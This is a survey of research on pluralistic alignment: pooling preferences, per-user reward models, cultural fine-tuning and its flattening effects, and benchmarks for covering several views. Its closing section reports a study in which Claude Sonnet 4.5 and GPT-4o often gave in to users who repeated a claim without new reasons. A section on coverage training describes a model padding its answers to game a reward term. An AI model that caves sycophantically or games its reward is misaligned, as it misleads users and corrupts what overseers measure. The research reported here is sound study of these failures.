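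*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts that standard training can violate both axioms. In a crude example, a unanimous preference is lost because the reward model scores answers only by their length. If annotators usually prefer longer answers, the model will score a clumsy reply of 100 words above a good one of 90, even if everyone prefers the good one. The theorem is more surprising because it covers annotators whose own rankings come from weighted sums of the same features the model uses. Any one annotator's weights would order the unanimous pair correctly, but the pooled weights may reverse it, because comparisons that are more numerous or involve larger differences in features have more influence on training.

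This failure arises because a reward model has to generalise from a limited set of features. Borda count itself always respects unanimity when each answer can have any score. Later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible reward models. The proofs show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) adapts the axioms to incomplete data, where each annotator has compared only some pairs of answers. Under its definition, a preference between two answers is unanimous only if every annotator has compared them, which rarely happens in a large dataset.

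A linear rule based on Copeland's method, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, satisfies both axioms but does not protect minorities. In the two-group example, 60% of people prefer the abrupt reply to the religious one, so majority consistency requires the reward model to rank the religious reply last.

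## Adapting a model to a culture or a person

A rule for combining preferences produces one mixture of replies for everybody. In the two-group example, the best mixture has an average value of 0.60. If the model gave each user the reply they wanted, every reply would be worth 1. To do this, developers have to learn different preferences separately and then find out which ones apply to the person asking. If the model chose the wrong reply for more than 40% of users, always giving the secular one would be better on average.

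### A variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent whatever makes people's preferences differ as an unknown variable z, a list of numbers for each person. The method needs several comparisons from the same person, but not her age, religion or nationality. It works as follows:

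1. A network called the encoder reads a few of one person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z.
2. The reward model receives a value of z drawn from that distribution, along with a prompt and an answer, and outputs a score r(x, y, z).
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the scores predict the person's choices.
4. The assistant then learns to write answers that score well for many different values of z.

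A new user makes a few comparisons, the encoder estimates her z, and the assistant answers accordingly. The training objective in step 3 is to maximise

average of log P(recorded choices | z) − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

where P is the Bradley–Terry formula with r(x, y, z) as the score, q is the encoder's distribution, and p(z) is a fixed distribution that applies before anyone has made a choice. The KL term discourages the encoder from treating a person as more unusual than her choices justify.

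A simplified case shows why a few comparisons can be enough. Suppose 60% of users are secular, 40% are religious, and each user chooses the reply that matches her outlook 80% of the time. After one religious choice, the probability that a user is religious rises from 40% to 73%. After three such choices, it is 98%. The encoder learns to make similar inferences without anyone defining the groups in advance. But it can't infer how a user mourns if she has chosen only between long and short answers. Poddar and colleagues therefore also use the encoder's uncertainty to choose the most informative questions.

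The method addresses the problem with the college-admissions chatbot, which rarely mentioned the Pell Grant because most of its users were well off. A student who chose answers about financial aid in a few comparisons would hear about the grant, and wealthier students would not have to. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, can show that users disagree about answers that mention the grant, but it cannot predict which answer a particular student would prefer.

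Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the reward model might give one user scores between 0 and 1 and another scores between 0 and 100. The second user's preferences would then dominate the assistant's training. Poddar and colleagues use a pairwise classification scheme to keep every user's rewards within the same bounds. Their method improved on earlier approaches in three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks, and its reward models for the language tasks were 10–25% better. Those tasks involved conflicting preferences, such as for detailed or concise answers, so the results are weak evidence about cultural differences.

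### Smaller models for communities

Many developers build products on a commercial model they can't retrain. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the main model unchanged and connects it to several smaller community models. Each community model learns from ordinary text written by or for one community, so nobody has to compare answers. The standard set has six versions of Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media.

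If a user asks for a particular perspective, every community model writes a comment on the question. The main model selects the comment that best reflects that perspective and writes an answer with the comment in its prompt. To match a population instead, the main model calculates its answer probabilities once for each comment, and the system averages them, weighted by each community's share of the population. For example, the main model might give a secular reply 90% of the time with a secular comment and 10% of the time with a religious one. If the secular community has a weight of 60% and the religious community 40%, the model gives the secular reply 58% of the time. In a third mode, the main model combines all the comments into one answer.

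The researchers tested the first mode on OpinionQA by asking models to answer as members of different American groups. The table shows how often a model's most probable answer matched the group's most common one. The alternatives were using the model alone, instructing it to reflect diverse values, and sending each question to a single community model.

| Kind of group | Llama 2 13B, best alternative | Llama 2 13B with community models | ChatGPT, best alternative | ChatGPT with community models |
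|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 47.3% | 54.1% | 48.5% | 54.0% |
| Religion | 42.2% | 46.7% | 54.6% | 55.9% |
| Race | 47.5% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Average of eight kinds | 45.6% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 56.4% |

Political groups benefited most on average, as expected from community models trained on political text. ChatGPT gained only 1.3 points for religious groups. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can add a model for a missing community without retraining anything else. But the developer still needs text from that community, which is hardest to find for people who publish little online. The main model also chooses which comment fits a group, so any stereotype it has learned can affect the choice. With six communities, matching a population takes six comments and six runs of the main model for every question.

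### Training on disagreements

A country's comparisons mostly record preferences that people share everywhere, such as for a clear answer over a garbled one. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, try to concentrate training on the rest. They start with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and use it to sort one country's comparisons. If an annotator chose answer A over answer B, the global model gives that choice the probability

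p = σ(g(x, A) − g(x, B))

where g is the global model's score. The method, SCPO, discards the pair if p is above a threshold, because the global model has already learned that preference. It gives each remaining pair the weight

w = min(1, p / (1 − p))

and fine-tunes a copy of the global model to minimise −w × log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where r is the new model's score. An additional setting makes the weights sharper or more even. A pair with p = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67, and one with p = 0.1 gets only 0.11. Oh and colleagues give strong disagreements less weight because they are more likely to be errors or extreme opinions. The most divergent answers in their data included one about slices of cheesecake that ended in stray computer code.

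Reward models were built for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries, starting from a small reward model called OpenAssistant.

| Training | All test comparisons | Comparisons where the annotator disagrees with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
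| All the country's comparisons, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone produced a model that contradicted the global one too often, even on ordinary questions. Adding the weights fixed this, and the result scored 1.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning while using about 58% of the data. A random selection of the same size reached only 60.3%, so choosing pairs by disagreement did help. But when the researchers started from the larger Tülu 3 reward model, the tuned combination scored 61.8%, against 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

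The last column shows a more basic limit. When people in a country disagreed with the global model, the tuned model still agreed with the global model 71% of the time, almost as often as after ordinary fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score in this column as a warning that a model has become skewed. However, the weighting treats a preference as less trustworthy the further it is from the global model's. If the global model strongly favours secular condolences, a devout annotator's choice of a prayer will count for very little.

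SCPO also brought reward models closer to national survey answers, raising average similarity from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, though the score for Australia fell slightly. The test covered only four countries, selected partly because SCPO had beaten ordinary fine-tuning there. All the training conversations were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico.

### Labels from the base model

If a base model has read enough about a group, developers may be able to extract the group's values without asking anyone. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, start from the idea that a person's values tend to fit together, so a position on one issue makes some positions on others more likely. Their procedure has four steps:

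1. Write claims about a group, such as that most Brazilians think women should have equal rights with men, and label each one true or false at random.
2. Calculate how well the base model can predict each label from all the others. The total is the coherence score.
3. Change labels repeatedly, keeping changes that raise the score. Early in the search, also accept some that lower it, so that the search does not get stuck.
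4. Put the final labels into a finished model's prompt as examples, and ask it new questions about the group.

They tested this on 13 countries with Llama 3.1 70B. The finished model predicted a country's most common survey answer 63.9% of the time without examples and about 71% of the time with them, whether the examples' labels were inferred or taken from the survey. The inferred labels were only 72–89% accurate, depending on the country. When the researchers replaced them with equally accurate but less coherent labels, the model's accuracy averaged 67.0% across folds, so consistency between the examples contributed to the gain.

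The result supports the suggestion that a model can know about views it rarely expresses, but the gains were uneven. Turkey and Jordan benefited greatly, Nigeria and Russia did not benefit significantly, and accuracy for Brazil fell. For three of the worst-served countries, Mahbub and colleagues added one human label in each of four test runs. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70% when they asked about the claim with the least certain label, and 42% when they picked a claim at random. It is encouraging that so little human input can help, though such a large effect from one label also suggests that the search is unstable for Nigeria.

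The survey test counts only the most common answer as correct. If 51% of Nigerians agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" gets full marks, even though its answers leave out the other 49%.

### Survey answers as training pairs

Surveys already record the values of people whom preference datasets miss. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out that PRISM includes nine people from India, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. They used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the WVS with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

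They kept 41 of its 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as attending religious services. From each of 20 countries they took 100 respondents who matched the national mix of sex, age and education. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model read the person's description and answers and wrote five requests for advice, each with one answer that fitted the person's views and one that went against them. A second prompt expanded the answers to the usual length of a chatbot's reply. In one request, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it.

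The result is about 500,000 training pairs. The researchers checked 50 by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the survey answers, though some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with about 18,000 preference pairs each. A model could do well on more WVS questions just by learning patterns specific to the survey, so they tested these versions against GLOBE, a study of more than 17,000 middle managers that scores societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and planning for the future. The models answered 900 everyday dilemmas, an AI judge placed each answer on a seven-point scale, and the researchers compared each model's averages with its country's GLOBE scores. The average error fell by 15.7% for Japan and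 27.7% for India, with the other countries in between. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by no more than 6.3%.

Human evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan also compared answers from the trained and original models and judged which was more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's answers 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers had selected dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the contrast would be smaller in ordinary use.

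### When fine-tuning flattens cultures

A model can move closer to every country's values while its portrayals of those countries become nearly the same. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested for this with six models of four to nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, China, Jordan and the United States. The models then played the roles of 80 other people from each country and answered 31 questions, each worded in three ways. The prompts gave each person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

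Both of the study's measures use the similarity between two answers, a and b. For a question with n ordered options, it is

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

For a question with unordered options, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer for a described person and that person's real answer. Diversity is the average of (1 − similarity), where similarity compares the model's answers for two people from different countries. Both measures run from 0 to 100, and real people's answers have a diversity of 37.9.

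Alignment rose in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, and diversity fell sharply in all of them. The table shows the fall in diversity for models trained on all 14 countries.

| Model | Diversity | Matches the most common human answer | Different answers used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
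| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| People | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data gave similar results, with diversity between 0.5 and 10.6. Gemma 2 had the diversity of 0.5, which means it gave practically the same answers whichever country was in the prompt.

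The researchers attribute much of this to models settling on the most common human answer. When asked how often they attend religious services, for example, the fine-tuned models mostly chose the option that 39% of people had chosen. But this seems to be only part of the explanation, because the table shows that after training, Gemma 2 gave almost everyone the same answer to a question, yet its answers matched the most common human one less than half the time.

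Other answers drifted towards a cautious middle option. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "not very much". Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that this option scores well because it is close to most people's answers. By their measure, though, always answering "somewhat" would score about 79 for alignment on this question, compared with about 74 for "not very much". The drift was therefore a mistake even if alignment were the only goal, and its cause is unclear.

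### How much of the loss is real

The two measures partly conflict by design. Suppose people with the same description split 60–40 between two unordered answers. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 60 on alignment, while one that gives both answers in the right proportions scores only 52. If two countries both have this split, the first model scores 0 on diversity and the second scores 48. The alignment score therefore rewards some flattening, and even perfect predictions would vary less than real answers, as in Ziaei's survey experiment.

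The human figure of 37.9 also combines differences between countries with differences between individuals. If every country were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, this measure would give a diversity of 50 even though the countries were identical. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the test also could not detect less probable answers that were still fairly likely.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing whole countries' average scores. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differed by 0.494 points on average, but the five trained models differed by only 0.089. Each model had moved towards its own country's profile, but together the models kept only 18% of the difference between countries. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, without DPO, kept 23%, and a second pass through the data raised this to 30%. Flattening therefore occurs with more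 than one survey and more than one training method, though its size depends on both.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang offer an explanation based on earlier research, which suggests that training favours simple solutions that use few independent directions in a network's internal representations. If fine-tuning is limited to a few directions, the most common cultural patterns may displace the rest. To look for this effect, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them into one set per model. In most cases, less than 10% of the original set remained after fine-tuning, and there were less than half as many newly active neurons as there were neurons in the original set.

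These counts fit the explanation but don't establish it. A small group of neurons can represent many distinctions in combination, so the number of active neurons is a poor measure of how much a model can represent. Cause may also run the other way, since learning to answer everyone alike might lead a model to use fewer neurons. The researchers did not change the neurons to see whether diversity returned, and they say their analysis is not a "rigorous causal validation". The PLURAL results also count against a fixed limit, since more training on the same data increased the differences between countries.

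The paper's warning about minorities needs a similar qualification. Qwen2.5's alignment with the worst-served group of Nigerians fell from 51.5 to 37.6, but alignment with that group rose in three of the six models after training on all 14 countries. It fell in all six only when the researchers removed the American and Australian data, which is puzzling because the Nigerian data stayed in.

The objection applies most directly to fine-tuning on a country's answers. It applies less to a reward model with a variable for each user, which is meant to explain differences between people instead of predicting one answer for a whole group. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest an untested remedy, which is to transfer knowledge from an earlier model in a way that protects less common cultural patterns.

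### Stereotypes and differences within countries

An accurate national average can still lead to the wrong answer for an individual. If 70% of people in a country want the religious reply, a model that gives it to every user there is wrong for the other 30%. Such a model would do well in the PLURAL evaluation, where evaluators judged which answer was more typical of their country. Agarwal and colleagues also asked evaluators which answer matched their own values, but analysed only the judgements of typicality because their sample was too small to represent each nation. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japan values harmony and unity, but that individual expression mattered more to them personally.

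Their reply to the charge of stereotyping is that survey answers are better evidence than a language model's impression of a country. They tested this for India with two training sets of about 5,000 pairs each. Pairs based on invented Indian personas reduced the error by 7.0%, and pairs based on survey answers reduced it by 18.1%. Survey data can correct a model's picture of a country, but even an accurate picture doesn't justify assuming that every citizen fits it. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it is unclear where stereotyping begins, since a model that ignores national tendencies also erases cultural differences.

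An alternative is to adapt models to smaller groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, divided Americans, Poles and Chinese people into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and fine-tuned each model on the five groups it served worst. For the Polish model Bielik, this took fewer than 1,200 training pairs and reduced misalignment by 16.8%, and all five groups benefited. The worst-served groups were older Americans before the fine-tuning and older Chinese people afterwards. The country-level breakdown also indicated that some of the error had moved from one population to another. The change in the worst-served groups would prove little by itself, since five groups will always rank last.

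Even small groups contain a great deal of disagreement. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier research in which age, gender, education and similar traits explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks. Developers can respond by keeping individual answers in the data. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) had votes from five Indonesian annotators on each question. Training on all five votes gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for training on the majority's answer. Their experiments also suggest that cultures don't always need separate models. They had only 203 labelled Sri Lankan questions, and a model trained jointly on Chinese, Indonesian and Sri Lankan data scored 87.3% on Sri Lankan questions, compared with 83.4% for one trained on the Sri Lankan data alone.

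### Mixed backgrounds, guesses and privacy

A method that assigns everyone to one country will poorly represent a woman who grew up in Mexico and lives in Canada. PRISM records both where people were born and where they live, but SCPO trains a separate reward model for each country. Oh and colleagues describe an alternative called PAL, which treats each user as a weighted combination of several typical sets of preferences. But this woman may want a religious reply about bereavement and thoroughly secular advice about work, and an average of the two cultures would be wrong in both cases. A reward model with a user variable can in principle learn that her preferences depend on the subject, if her comparisons cover both subjects.

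Developers could guess a user's group from her name, location or language, but the guess may be wrong, and she may not share her group's majority preference. Suppose 90% of the users a developer assigns to a country are actually from there, and 70% of people from that country want the religious reply. If half of the misidentified users also want it, giving that reply to everyone assigned to the country is right 68% of the time. Perfect identification would raise this only to 70%. A better approach is to let users indicate what they want, either by comparing a few pairs of replies, as Poddar and colleagues propose, or by stating the perspective they want, within whatever limits the developer sets. Stating a perspective works only if one-sided training has not weakened the model's ability to follow such instructions.

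Asking about preferences instead of demographics can still reveal private information. Someone who chooses the reply with a prayer three times has told the system a good deal about her religion, even if no form asked for it. Using the PLURAL data, Agarwal and colleagues summarised each respondent by the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, with about 50 pairs per person. From these summaries alone, a simple classifier picked the right country out of five 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, a language model that knew each person's background had written the pairs, so real choices might reveal less.

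Federated training partly protects users' privacy, because their comparisons never reach the developer. A developer can also delete a user's variable when the conversation ends, but must then ask her the same questions next time. A preference she writes herself, such as "I'm a practising Catholic", is no less sensitive than a list of numbers, but she can read it, correct it and decide when to leave it out.

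## Answers that set out several views

A model can serve people who disagree, even without information about its users, by including several views in one answer. If tuned models already do this, some of the variety they seem to have lost may remain within each answer. Suppose a base model answers the message about a loss five times, with three secular replies and two religious ones, while a tuned model mentions both prayer and counselling every time. The tuned model's replies are almost identical, but each one gives the user more options than a reply from the base model.

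Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training mostly removes unhelpful answers and combines the useful content of many base-model answers into one longer answer. Their argument is the best reply to the claim that tuning causes collapse, because most measures of variety compare separate answers and would count this change as a loss.

### One long answer instead of several short ones

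Lake and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, such as one for help with time management. They sampled five answers to each. Similarity in the table is the number of distinct words two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| | Controversial, base | Controversial, chat | Open-ended, base | Open-ended, chat |
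|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answers | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Average length (words) | 37 | 412 | 149 | 552 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.78 | 3.08 | 4.94 |

The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's, as critics would expect. To find out what was missing, the researchers had GPT-4 judge how much of each base answer's content the chat model's answer contained. When the chat model's answer left out a lot of a base answer's content, that base answer was mostly unhelpful. The chat model's answer usually covered the helpful ones.

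GPT-4 also labelled each answer to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most base-model answers took one side, while the chat model's answers shifted markedly and consistently towards "both".

These tests share a weakness. GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, so it may rate an answer as unhelpful partly because tuned models don't write that way. The "both" label is also coarse, since an answer can give two sides of a question and leave out every religious reason for either. Lake and colleagues tested only English and only models of up to seven billion parameters. They did not study opinions tied to identity, and they note that their method can't detect views missing from the base model.

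Their own figures also show that answers can be uniform without being long. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions averaged 98 words, a quarter the length of the chat model's, and were even more alike (0.45).

Later work supports the argument only in part. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) disputes the idea that only unhelpful content disappears. It compares ten answers per question from the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B on 200 questions. When grouped by similar wording, the base model's answers formed an average of 9.26 groups per question and the tuned model's formed 3.58. The base answers looked meaningful on inspection. However, two answers that make the same point in different words fall into different groups. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so some of the lost variety probably consisted of false answers.

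Both this study and the one by Karouzos and colleagues, which found a 78% loss of variety on conversations about values, compared separate answers, so neither result is conclusive here. A direct test has to count the views within each answer.

### Counting the views in an answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a test, OvertonBench, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The test had 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. For each of three questions, each participant wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

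An algorithm then grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. An answer represents a view if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". For a question x,

coverage(x) = (number of views the answer represents) / (number of views found)

and a model's score is its average coverage over all questions. On a question about carbon emissions, for example, the algorithm found four groups. OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the one that favoured regulation, with 80% of the participants. Llama 4 Maverick represented only one that wanted to protect the economy as well, with 5%. Both models get 0.25. A weighted version of the score counts participants instead of groups, and gives them 0.80 and 0.05.

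The table shows five of the eight models, with scores adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All questions | Political | Everyday values | All questions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

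The average over all eight was 0.39. An answer that satisfied exactly one group on every question would score 0.17, so the models' answers tend to include more than one view, as Lake and colleagues would expect. But about 60% of groups did not feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested no base models, so the study can't show whether tuning raised or lowered coverage.

Models also missed many majority views. A model that satisfied only the largest group each time would get a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. On gun control, seven of the eight models satisfied no group at all. An answer that touches on everyone's concerns may leave each person feeling only partly represented. A participant could reasonably give a 3 to an answer that states her view accurately in one sentence out of six, so an answer of ordinary length may not be able to get a perfect score.

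Some of the views represent very few people. About 60 participants answered each question. On the question about dismissing government workers, the algorithm split them into 19 groups, averaging about three people each. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, which suggests that the groups differ in substance. But part of that gap arises because the algorithm used the same votes to form the groups.

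### Automated judges

Repeating this study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the political questions. For each prediction, they gave the model the participant's written view and ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when the average of those seven ratings was used as the prediction.

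The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still human. If we rank all eight models by their automated scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh, raises it to 0.68.

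The published scores for models from the second half of 2025 depend entirely on this judge. Its scores on the political questions were 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, but these are too uncertain to rank the models.

*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, helps explain why automated counting is difficult. It found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. For example, if a reply grants that prayer comforts many people but recommends a counsellor, a model acting as judge might wrongly count the reply as representing the religious view.

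Mentioning a topic is also easier than expressing a perspective. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones. When told to write as different people, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered whole perspectives considerably less well. A reply to the message about a loss could likewise mention prayer, but only as a way to relax.

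### Training for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to set out several views without being prompted to. Their reference views come from ValuePrism, a dataset that links 31,000 everyday situations to 218,000 values, rights and duties. A language model generated these perspectives, and people later reviewed them. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and used a language model to add perspectives where a situation had fewer than five. They call the results human perspectives, but people mainly reviewed them rather than wrote them, so views that no model generated could easily be missing. They acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

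The model first learned from 16,000 machine-written examples to list perspectives and then summarise them. Reinforcement learning followed. Leaving aside that the researchers award the first two terms in steps, the reward was

1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that match one in the model's list. A small network measures how similar two perspectives are, and each perspective can match only one other. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the list divided by its length. The format term adds at most 0.2 for a consistent layout.

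Suppose there are five reference perspectives on the message about a loss, and the model lists prayer, asking God for comfort, counselling and time with friends. If the first two count as duplicates and the list matches three of the references, coverage is 0.6 and uniqueness is 0.75. The reward is 0.9 + 0.225, or about 1.13, plus the format term. Replacing the duplicate with one that matches a fourth reference would raise the 1.13 to 1.5.

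When the researchers removed the uniqueness term, the model padded its answers, which kept growing longer during training. When they gave uniqueness the same weight as coverage, the lists were more distinct but covered fewer of the reference views.

The table compares the trained models with others explicitly instructed to give several perspectives. The first score, from 0 to 100, estimates how strongly the answers imply the reference perspectives. The second uses OvertonBench's questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

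| Model | Researchers' own test | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructed | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructed | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On the researchers' own test, the trained three-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones, including GPT-5.4. On the outside questions it fell behind GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS and Modular Pluralism, the system that combines several community models. This is probably because the first test comes from the same dataset as the training, so the model had learned what kinds of perspectives that dataset contains. In both tests, training the small model still worked better than only giving it instructions, though a gain of 0.033, as scored by an automated judge, is weak evidence.

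### Reasonable views and false balance

An Overton-pluralistic answer should include every reasonable view, and someone has to decide which views those are. OvertonBench includes any view the algorithm finds among its American participants, while Fu and colleagues include whatever is in their dataset. One of OvertonBench's questions is whether women should mostly be homemakers, and opinion might well divide differently in another country. Wu and Bodhwani suggest keeping a separate set of reference views for each population.

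Developers already limit the range of views their models present. *POW* (2025), an audit of models' political range, found that most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing views combined with social liberalism. Each new generation of Meta's Llama models covered a wider range, up to half of the political map.

Presenting more views can also create false balance between fringe and mainstream positions, and OvertonBench's unweighted score can reward this. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented two groups containing 82% of participants but scored 0.15, because the other 18% formed eleven groups. To score higher, it would have to satisfy some of those small groups, regardless of what they believe about a practice that major medical associations reject as harmful. The "both" label that Lake and colleagues used has the same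 problem. One of their questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that argued both sides would count as more pluralistic than a plain "no".

Weighting views by their popularity reduces the incentive to include fringe positions, but it also gives less weight to the views of real minorities, and a popular view can be false. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that evaluators should check both how many views an answer covers and whether each one has support. An answer can also state how common a view is and how good the evidence for it is, but neither version of the OvertonBench score measures whether it does.

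Models also make the opposite mistake and leave out real disagreement. Someone who asks when Malaysia became independent, for example, should probably hear about both 1957 and 1963. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, and none reliably acknowledged the dispute. Step-by-step reasoning did more harm than good.

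Many requests need one answer. In one of OvertonBench's questions, a user has lent a friend £100, hasn't been repaid, and wants to know how to raise the subject tactfully. The user needs words to say to the friend, and a survey of attitudes to debt wouldn't help much. Someone who asks for a eulogy needs a single text, with or without a prayer. For requests like these, a model has to reply with a question about what the user wants, or with a default answer and an offer to change it. OvertonBench measures whether participants think an answer represents them, so it can't show whether a broader answer is also more useful.

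### Views that disappear under pressure

A model may set out several views in its first answer and drop them in the next. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that coverage measures miss this because they don't track how a conversation develops. Suppose 60% of users are secular, 40% are religious, and a model agrees with each of them. Its answers match the population's proportions exactly, but no user sees a view other than their own.

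Researchers trace sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user, to preference training. Earlier research found that people sometimes prefer well-written agreement to correct disagreement, and that reward models learn the same preference. This could happen even if all the annotators had the same values, so it is a different problem from pooling their preferences.

To test for it, they wrote 198 two-message conversations on subjects such as health, money and relationships. In the first message, the user asks for advice and makes a claim. In the second, she insists on a stronger version of the claim without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received all 198 conversations and GPT-4o received 100. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the answers.

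| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198) | GPT-4o (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position based on a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average repair score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The repair score for a conversation is S × G × R, based on the model's second answer. S is 1 if the answer acknowledges the limits of a view, and G is 1 if it points out a conflict with other views or with evidence. R is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 in mixed cases and 0 if it gives in. If S or G is 0, the score is 0.

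The samples are large enough to show that both models often shifted on these prompts. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 79%. With 100 conversations, GPT-4o's figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The researchers call the study illustrative because they wrote the prompts themselves and designed the second message as a stress test. They also did not test the models before preference training, so the results can't show that this training caused the behaviour.

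Shifting towards the user's view could be right in the third of conversations where her claim was broadly correct. The annotators were also told to code unclear cases as giving in, which probably overstates how often it happened, although Vishwarupe and colleagues say this understates it.

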